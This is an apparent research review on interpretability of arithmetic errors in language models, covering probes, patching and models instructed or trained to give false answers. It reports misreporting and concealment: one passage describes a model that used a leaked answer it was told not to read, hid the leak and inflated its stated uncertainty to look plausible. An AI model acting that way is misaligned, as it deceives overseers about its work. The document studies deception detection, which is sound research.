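In 147 + 255, the model might estimate 0.99 and correctly round it down to 0, in which case it never had the right carry, only a number close to it. Or it might estimate 1.02 and misread that in later layers, so that the right carry was present until the read-out. The formula gives the same error rate for both because it contains only the total noise.

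Wen and colleagues conclude that models often keep a correct carry potential but fail when selecting the token, which matches the second description. Their formal model matches the first, because it adds the noise to the estimate before rounding. The repair experiment suggests a mixture of the two. A probe could still extract the right carry in about two-thirds of the slips, so the activation often contained information that the model's output didn't reflect. In the remaining third, the carry may have been wrong, or the probe may have been unable to read it.

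They also tested whether changing the estimate changes the answer. When a column sum ends in 3, a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They subtracted the average activation for correct 4s from the average for correct 5s, then shifted individual activations along the resulting direction by an amount α.

| True digit | Stated digit | Φ | Push that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
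| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | 0.5 |

The two wrong answers needed smaller pushes to flip than the two right ones, as the noise account predicts for values near a whole number. But the direction that separates a carry of 2 from a carry of 1 also separates a stated 5 from a stated 4. Pushing along it near the output should therefore raise the logit of 5 relative to 4, and an answer that won narrowly would need a smaller push to flip, whether or not the model represents a continuous carry. The test shows that the wrong answers won narrowly, but it is weaker evidence about why.

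Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on probes and two-dimensional maps of the activations and have not traced the circuit that does the addition. They also mainly studied addition, in models that give each digit its own token. The first and last digits of the answers don't follow the same error pattern as the middle digits. A minority of slips seem to involve a wrong column sum, and these slips are scattered across the maps, while carry errors lie along the borders between neighbouring digits.

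### A carry that was never worked out

The noise account assumes that the model uses all the columns to the right, though imprecisely. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue that some models use only one.

The full carry chain for 147 + 255 runs from right to left:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
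| Units | 7 + 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A language model has to write the 4 first. In the tens column, 4 + 5 = 9, which produces a carry only if the units do, so a model that ignores the units has to guess between 3 and 4. (The small networks of Quirke and colleagues mark a column that sums to 9 as U.)

Baeumel and colleagues tested this on three-digit sums with Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write answers one digit at a time. Just before the models wrote the hundreds digit, linear probes identified the answer's units digit with less than 24% accuracy at every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. The probes identified the tens digit noticeably better. The researchers then compared five kinds of sum, with 100 examples of each.

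| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral: hundreds digit right | Gemma: hundreds digit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where a one-digit lookahead would fail, but there are fewer of them than such a lookahead would produce. In the last two rows, the models got 71% to 86% right, while guessing would give 50%. They seem to have some information about the units, which is also consistent with the probe's above-chance accuracy. Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits at once, got all or nearly all of these sums right. It showed the same weakness with six-digit numbers, when a carry had to cross from one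 three-digit token to the next through a column that added up to 9.

Both accounts therefore predict trouble with 147 + 255, but researchers could distinguish them by varying the units. Φ for the hundreds digit is 0.90 in 150 + 240 and 0.99 in 155 + 244. A model that ignores the units should do equally badly on both. A model that uses them, with noise of 0.05, should fail about 2% of the time on the first and about 42% on the second. Qwen3-4B's error curve resembles the second prediction, so that model probably uses digits beyond the next column. Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger models do too.

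If Mistral writes 3 because it never took the units into account, the true digit wasn't anywhere in the network when it wrote the 3. The network held the correct column sum, 3, but a probe could find the missing carry only by working it out from the operands.

### Larger models and products

Much larger models also commonly get a carry wrong when a column's total is close to 10. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many answers contained a close carry error, in which the first wrong digit is one too low beside a column that totals 10, or one too high beside a column that totals 9. In others, the model had added the right numbers in the wrong alignment. For example, a model would make this error on 555,555 + 123,456 if it treated the second number as 1,234,560. Together, the two kinds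 explain 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

If a model fails on each close carry independently with probability p, its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues found that the position of the first carry error often matched this prediction closely, as expected if each error came from separate noise. But they had only the models' answers, and some models may have reasoned before replying, so the results can't show what the models represented internally.

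The noise account doesn't fit multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) applied it to products of two two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, and it fitted the error rates worse than a flat line would. They found that the model's wrong tens digits were usually off by an even number. This was true of 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong tens digits across products of all sizes, compared with the 44.4% expected from random wrong digits.

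In these slips, the model may have kept a digit's parity but lost its remainder after division by 5. This could happen if it represents digits on separate circles of periods 2 and 5. The evidence again comes only from outputs. The effect was weaker in two other small Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, which got far fewer products right.

### Looking for the layer that loses the result

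Qwen3-4B, like Gemma 2 2B, shows no sign of holding the true digit and then losing it. The true digit, the stated digit and the column sum all become readable rather suddenly at layer 24. Early decoding doesn't find either digit until about layer 30, so the model seems to work out the digit in one representation and later convert it to the one used for output.

In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, a version of their study of number embeddings, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report errors in Llama 3.2 3B that look more like the loss of a correct result. They applied wave-based probes to every layer and found the correct result in at least one layer for 56.8% of the errors in subtraction, 26.3% in multiplication and 94.4% in division. In division, layer 5 alone replaced a correct reading with a wrong one in over 10% of all cases.

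These percentages probably overstate how often the model had the answer. A probe that reads every layer has many chances to hit the right number by accident. With a 5% chance at each of 20 independent layers, it would do so at least once in 64% of cases. Real layers are not independent, but the readings tend to move gradually towards the true answer, so some may pass through it without the model having settled on it. A fairer test would count how often the same probes hit a particular wrong number of similar size.

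Štefánik and colleagues also removed suspect layers. In division, removing any one of three layers reduced errors by 27% to 64%. In multiplication, removing one of three layers raised accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%. This is causal evidence that those layers contribute to errors, but removing a layer stops everything it does, so the improvement doesn't show that the layer had been erasing a correct result. Štefánik and colleagues also caution that the probes find very few correct results in the lower layers, which limits how widely the method applies.

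*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives a clearer example of a late change. It reports that in three models a single MLP 85% to 93% of the way through the network overwrites a correct count with a wrong one. But removing another layer involved in one model's error changed the wrong answer without restoring the right one.

### Slips sorted by what survives

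A model can reach the same wrong answer in several ways, with different parts of the computation correct in each. Suppose a model that writes its answer digit by digit gives 147 + 255 as 302 instead of 402.

| Kind of slip | How the model arrives at 302 | What survives | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread operand | It adds 147 and 155 | The adding mechanism, but not both operands | None |
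| Missing carry | It never takes the units into account | The hundreds column sum, 3 | 2 |
| Misjudged carry | It estimates 0.99 instead of 1.02 | The column sum and a nearly correct carry | 2 |
| Outweighed parts | It has the column sum 3 and the carry 1, but the digit 3 still gets a higher logit than 4 | Everything needed for the 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Lost result | It works out the 4, and a later layer changes or misreads it | The true digit, at least for some layers | 4 |

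The evidence for these kinds of error varies. Kadlčík and colleagues showed that correcting a few badly encoded operands reduces errors, so misread operands cause some slips. Misalignment in long sums would have a similar effect, since the model would add the wrong digits in each column. The best evidence for missing carries is the accuracy of Mistral and Gemma on columns that add to 9. In long products, the equivalent of a missing carry is a running total that small transformers fail to form.

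In some of Qwen3-4B's slips, a probe could read both the column sum and the carry, so the right parts may have been present but outweighed. In many of the other slips, the model probably got the carry wrong. If a model uses a set of heuristics like the one Nikankin and colleagues describe, a wrong number could also outweigh the right one without any single heuristic being wrong.

The best example of a lost result is still Llama 3.1 8B's errors on month problems, where patching recovered the correct total from most of the failed prompts. Nobody has shown a lost result as directly in ordinary addition. GPT-J's answers that are wrong by exactly 10 are consistent with several of these kinds of error.

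## Models taught, told or rewarded to give a false number

When someone trains or tells a model to give a false number, or rewards it for doing so, we know why it gives that number, unlike when it makes an accidental error. Whether the model also had the true number still depends on how it got from the question to the false one.

### Two routes to 85

A model can compute a false answer from the true one. If it works out 95 for 36+59 and then subtracts 10, it had the true answer first, as the broken calculator did. A model can also give 85 without using the true answer, by recalling a stored 85 or copying one from the prompt. The network may still compute 95 in that case, but the 85 is no evidence that it did.

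| What leads to the false answer | Where the answer comes from | Does the model need 95? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to give ten less than the sum | Arithmetic on the operands | Yes, unless it takes a shortcut |
| Training data that pairs 36+59 with 85 | Memory | No |
| A user's remark that the sum is 85 | The prompt | No |
| An instruction to give any wrong number | Anywhere | No |
| An instruction to judge "36+59=95" falsely | The truth of the equation | It has to check 95, not produce it |

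A model can follow a rule that people define by the true value without computing that value, as with the shortcut in the first row. A model told to give ten less than 36 + 59 could take the ten from 36 and add 26 to 59. A model with separate paths for size and last digit, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, could lower its size estimate by ten and leave the last digit alone. Either method gives the required false answer on every sum without producing the true one, which is 95 in this example. So if a model follows the rule on sums it has never seen, a researcher can rule out a stored list of answers, but not these shortcuts.

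### Equations that Bob accepts

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appears in the prompt. In the addition task, the model sees a finished equation followed by a name, and answers True or False. When the name is Alice, the training labels are correct. When the name is Bob, an equation is labelled True only if the first digit of its result is one too high. For 436+359, which equals 795, the answer labelled True is 795 with Alice's name and 895 with Bob's.

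The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts to tell correct equations from incorrect ones. A probe can do this by reading either the truth or the model's upcoming answer, since the two agree for Alice, but they can differ for Bob. On Bob's prompts, probes at the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those at later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer. This pattern resembles the broken calculator more than Gemma's slips do, since in those slips the true and stated digits became readable at about the same depth. A probe could not find the truth just by reversing Bob's answer, because Alice and Bob would both reject a result such as 793.

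In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's easiest quarter of the problems and applied them to Bob's hardest quarter. (In addition, a problem counts as harder if its smaller operand is larger.) They measured each probe's AUROC and reported how much of the gap between two reference probes it closed:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on Alice's prompts with the correct labels.

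| Task | Logistic probe on answer pairs | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 81% | 87% |
| Subtraction | 49% | 68% |
| Multiplication | 88% | 74% |
| Modular arithmetic | 73% | 66% |
| Squaring | 75% | 63% |

The first kind of probe compares the activations when the researchers append "True" to a prompt with those when they append "False" to the same prompt. It had the highest average across all the tasks, including non-mathematical ones, at 75%. The second kind uses only the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect equations.

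Recovering a large share of the gap between floor and ceiling is still a weak result when the gap is small. In modular arithmetic, the floor is an AUROC of 0.48 and the ceiling is only 0.60, so recovering 73% of the gap gives about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In subtraction, the floor is 0.37 and the ceiling is 0.90, so recovering 49% of the gap gives about 0.63.

These scores partly reflect how hard it is to carry a probe over from Alice's easy problems to Bob's hard ones. When the researchers supplied correct labels for Bob's prompts too, probes on the last layer reached an AUROC of 0.862 on his hard problems, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. Both figures are averages over all the tasks, which include geography and film-style reviews as well as arithmetic. Training the models to answer wrongly for Bob evidently removed very little information about the right answer. In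 *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose repeated the experiment with Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Probes trained on Alice's prompts again tracked the correct answer on Bob's.

But a model in this experiment only judges a printed result, so it may never have computed 795. Alice and Bob disagree only about 795 and 895. A size estimate that is off by less than 50 can tell these apart, while the last digit can't, because both numbers end in 5. Such an estimate belongs to the second of the five grades, a correct part of the result. Other wrong results may require a finer check, but a model can reject 793 without working out the total, because 6+9 ends in 5.

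The probes therefore detect something closer to Herrmann and Levinstein's true-or-false mark than to a code for a number. It is also debatable whether the model is wrong, as Smith and colleagues suggest about such training, because "True" correctly predicts what Bob would answer to 895.

Mallen and colleagues also built detectors that learned the model's normal internal activity on Alice's easy problems and flagged anything unusual. On most of the arithmetic tasks, these detectors separated Bob's hard problems from Alice's almost perfectly. But the two sets of prompts differ in the name as well as in whether the answer is true, so a detector might be responding to the name.

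### 24 in the working, 48 in the answer

If a model writes out its working, the correct value may be readable in the text without a probe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains excerpts from a training transcript in which the model had to find the area S of a triangle. Its working reached −½S = −12, which gives the correct answer, S = 24. But it kept writing 48, remarked that it was doing so by accident, corrected itself several times, and gave 48 as its final answer. Training had rewarded 48 because of a faulty label.

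The attribution graph traces the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement, before the model had written any working. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. For a token in the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Most likely, the model had memorised 48 as the answer to this problem, rather than working out 24 and doubling it. The answer alone could not distinguish between these explanations.

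Interpretability explains only the false number, 48, here. The evidence for the true number, 24, is the model's written text. The graph for the 48 doesn't show whether the activations contained 24 before the model wrote it, and afterwards later tokens could copy it from the text. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with faulty labels, but not in ordinary use during a pilot.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same behaviour in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. The model also got stuck on variable names in code, repeatedly writing one name when its reasoning called for another, so faulty labels were not always the cause. Anthropic suggests that memorised sequences in general, not just memorised answers, can lead to this behaviour. The model usually recovered, but it sometimes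 gave up and returned something like an empty list.

A model can do the arithmetic correctly and write out the result, then still state a wrong number because a memorised sequence determines the next token. If nobody rewarded the wrong number, this is a slip, and the circuits for addition and multiplication don't explain it.

### True numbers in false reports

In another test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Some features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had intended to mislead.

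The attribution graph shows two competing paths to the output. One copied the tool's result through a feature for "ends in 92". The other, which had the stronger influence, led back to the user's description of the problem, where a feature for "ends in 91" had become active before the model called the tool. The model had apparently worked out the answer while reading the question.

This is good evidence that a frontier model from early 2026 could compute a result, keep it without writing it down, and use it later. That corresponds to the fourth and fifth grades, although the feature's label covers only the last two digits and the graph describes a single episode. If the copying path had been a little stronger, the model would have shown the user 492 while its activations still contained "ends in 91".

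Anthropic concluded that the false report came from this competition and not from an intention to deceive. Features related to deception and mistakes became active on the tokens after 491, and the activation oracle described the reply as deceptive at those tokens. But these features became active only after the model had written 491, so they can't have caused it to write that number.

The Mythos Preview card describes a false figure that did depend on a true one. An earlier version of the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It accidentally ran too broad a search, and the results included the answer, 0.917. The model submitted this value without disclosing the leak and deliberately widened its confidence interval, writing in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

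Here the model chose to state a false uncertainty because it had the true value. But it had read that value in the search results rather than computing it. Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version of the model.

### Working backwards from a hint

Sometimes a model states a number when it probably never had the true value. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hard problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4. In its written steps, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4.

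The attribution graph shows that Haiku worked backwards from the user's hint. Features for the 4 in the hint and the 5 in the upcoming multiplication fed into features for 4/5, which led to 0.8. Suppressing the features for the 4 or the 5 moved the reply away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's steps changed to arrive at the new one.

The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 isn't far off. That is luck, because a different hint would have led the model to give a different cosine. Closeness to the true value is therefore weak evidence of how the model arrived at its answer.

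When Haiku had to give this cosine without a hint, its graph contained no sign of a real calculation either. These graphs miss some of what a model does, so a hidden calculation is possible, but there is no evidence that Haiku held the true cosine. Haiku can compute √64, however, and it reached 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

A copied hint is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the model holds the right number. If a user suggested 85 for 36+59 and Haiku agreed, its paths for size and last digit might well have produced 95 anyway, because it can do that sum. Finding out would require examining those paths.

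### True or False on instruction

An instruction to answer falsely is most informative when there are only two possible answers. If half the statements in a test are true, a model that ignores them is wrong half the time. To be wrong much more often, it has to use the truth. Suppose it reverses the truth on a share k of the statements and guesses on the rest. The share of wrong answers is then

w = k + (1 − k)/2

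so k = 2w − 1. This is a minimum, because any statement that the model answers truthfully despite the instruction has to be offset by another that it reverses.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told several open models to be truthful or deceptive and had them judge statements with a single word. Some statements compared the sizes of two numbers. These are the shares that the models judged correctly:

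| Model | Told to be truthful | Told to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.8% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 65.2% |

When told to deceive, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 69% of the time. If half of the statements were true, its answer must have depended on whether the statement was true in at least 38% of cases. The minimum for Gemma 2 9B is 45%. Evidently, both models could at least sometimes work out which number was larger and then give the opposite answer.

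The other results do not show this. A model can score exactly 50% by always giving the same reply, and Qwen2.5 7B was still correct about two-thirds of the time. Long and colleagues' claim that all the models readily follow deceptive instructions is too strong for these comparisons.

Long and colleagues then trained probes to predict how Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would reply to simple factual statements. The probes did well under every instruction and were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers infer that the models keep the facts and that later layers switch the reply, but acknowledge that their probes can't prove this.

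A more basic problem with the inference is that a probe could recover the truth just by reading the model's upcoming reply. A model that obeys the instruction answers False to every true statement and True to every false one, so its reply gives the truth once the labels are swapped. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show whether the activation represents the truth or the reply. The same problem would arise if a model were told to give ten less than the sum, because the sum, 95, can be worked out from its answer, 85. If the model chooses its wrong number freely, the true value can't be worked out from the stated answer, and a probe that recovers 95 must have used other information.

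Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which features Gemma 2 9B uses when told to deceive. They split its layer 20 activations into 16,384 features and ranked them once by the weight a truth probe gave them and once by how sensitive the model's reply was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the replies. Deleting 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. The difference between the shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where deleting the shared features changed 12.2% of the replies and deleting the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

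The deletions did not make Gemma more truthful. Of its replies to 800 statements, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Its accuracy under the deceptive instruction had been 40% and did not increase. If the deleted features had carried the truth that the model was reversing, accuracy should have risen towards 50%, the level of guessing. The features seem more likely to have made the model answer "True", whether or not the statement was true.

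*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) comes closer to arithmetic, because the model has to infer the true value from two numbers. In one example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and a bit is 1 if P holds fewer items than Q and 0 otherwise. The true bit is 0, but the prompt doesn't state it. A linear probe could read the true bit in models that were instructed to give false answers or rewarded for giving them.

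The bit depends on which queue is longer and on which way round the rule is, and both vary between prompts. A linear probe can't combine two facts that are coded separately, just as it can't work out the last digit of a sum from separate codes for the operands, so the network must have combined them. This does not quite show that the network computed the bit specifically, because Merin found with random functions of two digits that a network can mix its inputs in a way that makes many results readable.

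It also doesn't show that the model used the bit to choose its false answer. In a steering test on an instructed model, pushing the activations along the recovered direction moved the share of truthful answers between about 37% and 52% when the true bit was 1, but the share stayed at zero when the bit was 0. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that the same push on every trial might simply favour one answer. The test can't separate that from an effect on truthfulness.

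### Lies with a free choice of answer

Most questions have many wrong answers, so a model can answer falsely without knowing the truth. For example, a random two-digit answer to 36+59 will be wrong almost 99% of the time, so a model told to give a wrong answer doesn't need to add the numbers.

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to lie in free answers to factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Early decoding showed candidates such as Sydney and Melbourne at the fixed formatting tokens between the question and the reply, so the model had begun to compute a false answer before the reply began.

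Blocking parts of the network showed that information about the subject of the question reached the formatting tokens around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie reached them around layers 11 and 12. The combined information then reached the last token around layer 13. Disabling the MLPs at the formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth.

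Switching off 12 of Llama's 1,024 attention heads had a similar effect. On questions that the model normally answered correctly, this reduced the rate of false answers under the instruction to about the rate without the instruction. The result shows that Llama could retrieve the right answer once those heads were off, but not that it had retrieved "Canberra" while preparing to answer "Sydney". A model could produce "Sydney" by retrieving a well-known Australian city, without ever retrieving the capital.

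*Rift* (2026) looked for the truth more directly in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. When the model was told to deceive, early decoding found the true answer at intermediate layers in only 5% to 15% of cases. This result gives little support to the idea that the model first computes the truth and then suppresses it. It isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because GPT-2's intermediate activations are hard to read with the output matrix. Pushing the activations in an honest direction raised the average number of correct answers on 20 new facts from 7.7 to 10.

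All of these experiments concern facts, comparisons or single bits. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have decoded the true sum or product from a model while it freely generated a different number on instruction. It is therefore an open question whether a model told to get 36+59 wrong works out 95 first.

The false numbers could indicate how much of the sum the model has worked out. If it answers such requests with 12 or 70, it may have done no arithmetic. If its answers mostly fall between 90 and 100, it has at least a rough estimate of the sum. But a model that picked from that range at random would give the correct answer, 95, about once in eleven attempts. If the model never gives 95, it must have more precise information than a rough estimate. That could be the whole sum, or only its last digit, which is enough to avoid the correct answer.

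## From a known circuit to a claim about one false answer

Suppose a user tells Llama 3.1 8B to answer sums wrongly, and it states 85 for 36+59. The model normally gets 98% of two-digit sums right, and researchers know roughly how it adds. Someone might therefore argue:

1. The model has a circuit that computes sums.
2. The circuit ran on this prompt.
3. It produced 95.
4. A later step replaced the 95 with 85.
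5. So the model held the true result while stating another.

Most research on arithmetic circuits supports only the first premise, that the circuit exists. The other three concern one particular run. A researcher who is 90% confident in each of the four premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% confident that all four are true (0.9⁴).

The conclusion could still be true if some of the premises were false. If the model recalled 95 from memory instead of calculating it, it still held 95. If 85 came from a separate route and got a higher logit, 95 may have stayed intact to the end. Premise 4 adds that the model derived the false answer from the true one.

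### The model has a circuit that computes sums

A method for finding circuits can seem to find one where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem with a 2009 brain-scanning study. Researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. Probes and even causal methods have likewise produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a margin of error and testing it against rival explanations.

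The addition circuits in language models pass a basic version of this test, because researchers can often predict how intervening on them will change the stated sum. A network with random weights has no correct sums to change. It is less clear how much of a model's addition a known circuit accounts for.

Attribution graphs describe a substitute for the model's MLPs. In an 18-layer test model, the best substitute, running by itself, chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts. Correcting its errors on each prompt makes the output match exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues note that the substitute may still use a different mechanism. The graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they show what information it moved between tokens but not why. An instruction to answer wrongly could work by changing what attention moves, which the graphs would not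 explain.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate informally that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples are successes, that even these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the selection is surely biased towards what their tools can detect. The model may still use circuits on the other prompts, but a researcher who wants to explain one particular false answer can't switch to an easier prompt.

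A model can also have two mechanisms for the same task. Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento", so it works out the state as an intermediate step. But it also has a shortcut to "Austin" that operates alongside this two-step route. A model could similarly have both a calculated and a memorised answer to a common sum such as 36+59.

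The best reply is that the argument requires only a circuit that computes sums, and an incomplete map can show that such a circuit exists. A researcher would need a fuller map to claim that nothing else in the network could have produced the 85.

Such full maps have also become less of a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because present-day safety work needs interpretability. One reason for the urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of that reasoning can be studied only with internal methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports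 a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic, proposing as a working hypothesis that people can understand most individual neurons without training a substitute, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, researchers could trace a false answer through the model's own neurons and avoid the substitute's errors, though they would still have to do the tracing for the prompt that produced that answer.

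### The circuit ran on this prompt

Researchers usually map arithmetic circuits on bare equations that the model answers correctly. When the model has to answer wrongly, the prompt is different, and the model may produce a wrong number without doing the addition.

There is good evidence that the later part of the circuit works in several formats. In Llama 3 8B, Naganna and colleagues found that a linear probe first passed 50% accuracy on the answer at layer 19, whether the problem was an equation, Python code or a word problem. In each of two smaller Llama models, this layer was also the same for all three formats. Switching off the neurons shared by all three formats damaged arithmetic in every format, while switching off random neurons had little effect.

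The earlier part of the circuit may transfer less well. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and others, in which the attention paths that bring the operands to the last token in direct arithmetic failed on word problems and code. Accuracy also varies with format. Llama 3 8B got 97% of a set of multiplications right when they were written as code, 75% as equations and 65% as word problems. In tests by Kisako and colleagues, Qwen3-4B got 92% of short calculations right in digits and 60% in number words, although the two circuits were similar, so a model can evidently use much the same circuit and still be less accurate.

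A model doesn't necessarily calculate a sum that appears in its prompt, since models use a different circuit when they only have to write the sum out in words. If "36+59" appears in a request for a wrong number, the model could respond without adding the numbers.

None of these experiments involved requests for false answers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a closer case, though not in arithmetic. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. Attention heads score an earlier token by matching its features with those at the current token. Here, features for harm combined with a refusal feature to lower the correct option's score, so the heads that normally select the answer stopped attending to that option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

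These results are preliminary, but they describe a false answer given when the part of the network that selects the answer was no longer getting its usual input, with no late replacement of a true answer. The accuracy of 48.1% is also close to guessing, whereas a model that always found the right option and reversed it would score zero. However, a mixture of honest and reversed answers could produce the same figure. If an instruction to answer sums wrongly kept attention from bringing the 59 to the last token, Llama would never compute 95.

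A researcher can check this by measuring, on the false run, whether the usual attention heads brought both operands to the last token and whether the neurons that build the sum responded as they do on honest runs. Haiku's paths for 36+59 did stay the same in one other setting, a conversation where the model went on to explain its method.

### The circuit produced 95

A circuit that runs can still produce the wrong number. Its overall accuracy doesn't show how often it is right when the model's answer is wrong, because the circuit's own errors cause some of those wrong answers. Suppose a circuit computes the wrong total on 2% of sums, and later layers turn a correct total into a wrong answer on another 1%. The circuit then computed the correct total in only about a third of the cases where the model answers wrongly.

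Unlike slips, false answers given on instruction aren't selected for circuit failures. If the circuit runs as usual, it will have computed the correct total for 98% of them. The main doubt about a slip is therefore whether the circuit produced 95, while for an instructed answer it is whether the circuit ran at all.

Patching seems to offer direct evidence about a single run. If a researcher copies part of an activation from the false run into another prompt and the model answers 95, that part would appear to contain the 95. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that the patch itself can create such an effect. The danger lies in patching a subspace, meaning only some directions within an activation, such as those that hold a helix. For a single direction v of length 1, the patch is

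patched activation = original + (p − q)v

where p is the copied activation's position along v and q is the original's.

In an invented example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 2 when the sum is 95 and 0 when it is 42, but no later layer reads it. The second can change the answer, but it is 0 on both runs. Copying the whole activation (2, 0) over (0, 0) has no effect, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Patching only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, gives p = √2 and q = 0, so the patched activation is (1, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had on neither run, and the answer changes. The patch has turned a difference in the unread coordinate into a change in the one that affects the answer.

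Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model that had to predict which of two named people a sentence would mention next. One direction inside an MLP seemed to encode the positions of the names, even though that MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a circuit. A search for the direction with the largest effect on the output can easily find one of these by mistake.

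Patching is still useful despite the illusion. The residual stream is less prone to it than the inside of an MLP, where the output matrix discards many directions. The two-coordinate example also suggests that researchers should suspect an illusion if patching part of an activation changes the answer but patching all of it does not.

### A later step replaced the 95

A researcher might read 95 after layer 18 and 85 after layer 25. The order alone doesn't show that the model turned 95 into 85, because the 85 could have come separately from memory. A better test is to change the early 95 and see whether the answer changes, as Haiku's did when researchers replaced Texas with California.

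Other parts of the model can compensate for such a change and hide its effect. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others in which disabling one part of a model activated other parts that are normally inactive on the task. If someone deletes the 95 and the model still states 85, the answer may not have depended on the 95, or a backup may have recomputed the 95 from the operands. The researcher can often tell which happened by reading the sum a few layers later, where a restored 95 would appear again.

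An intervention in the wrong place can also have no effect. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found features for that word at the line break before the second line. Steering these features changed the rhyme only when it was done at the line break, not at later tokens. Llama 3.1 8B prepares some of its false answers at formatting tokens before the reply begins, so editing only the last token could be too late.

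### So the model held the true result

Even if all four premises are true, the model may not treat 95 as the answer. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt that appears to make a model lie sometimes seems to change what the model believes instead. For example, a prompt might describe a shop whose till drops every carried ten, then ask for the total of 36 and 59. The model might compute 95 as a step towards 85, the total the till would show.

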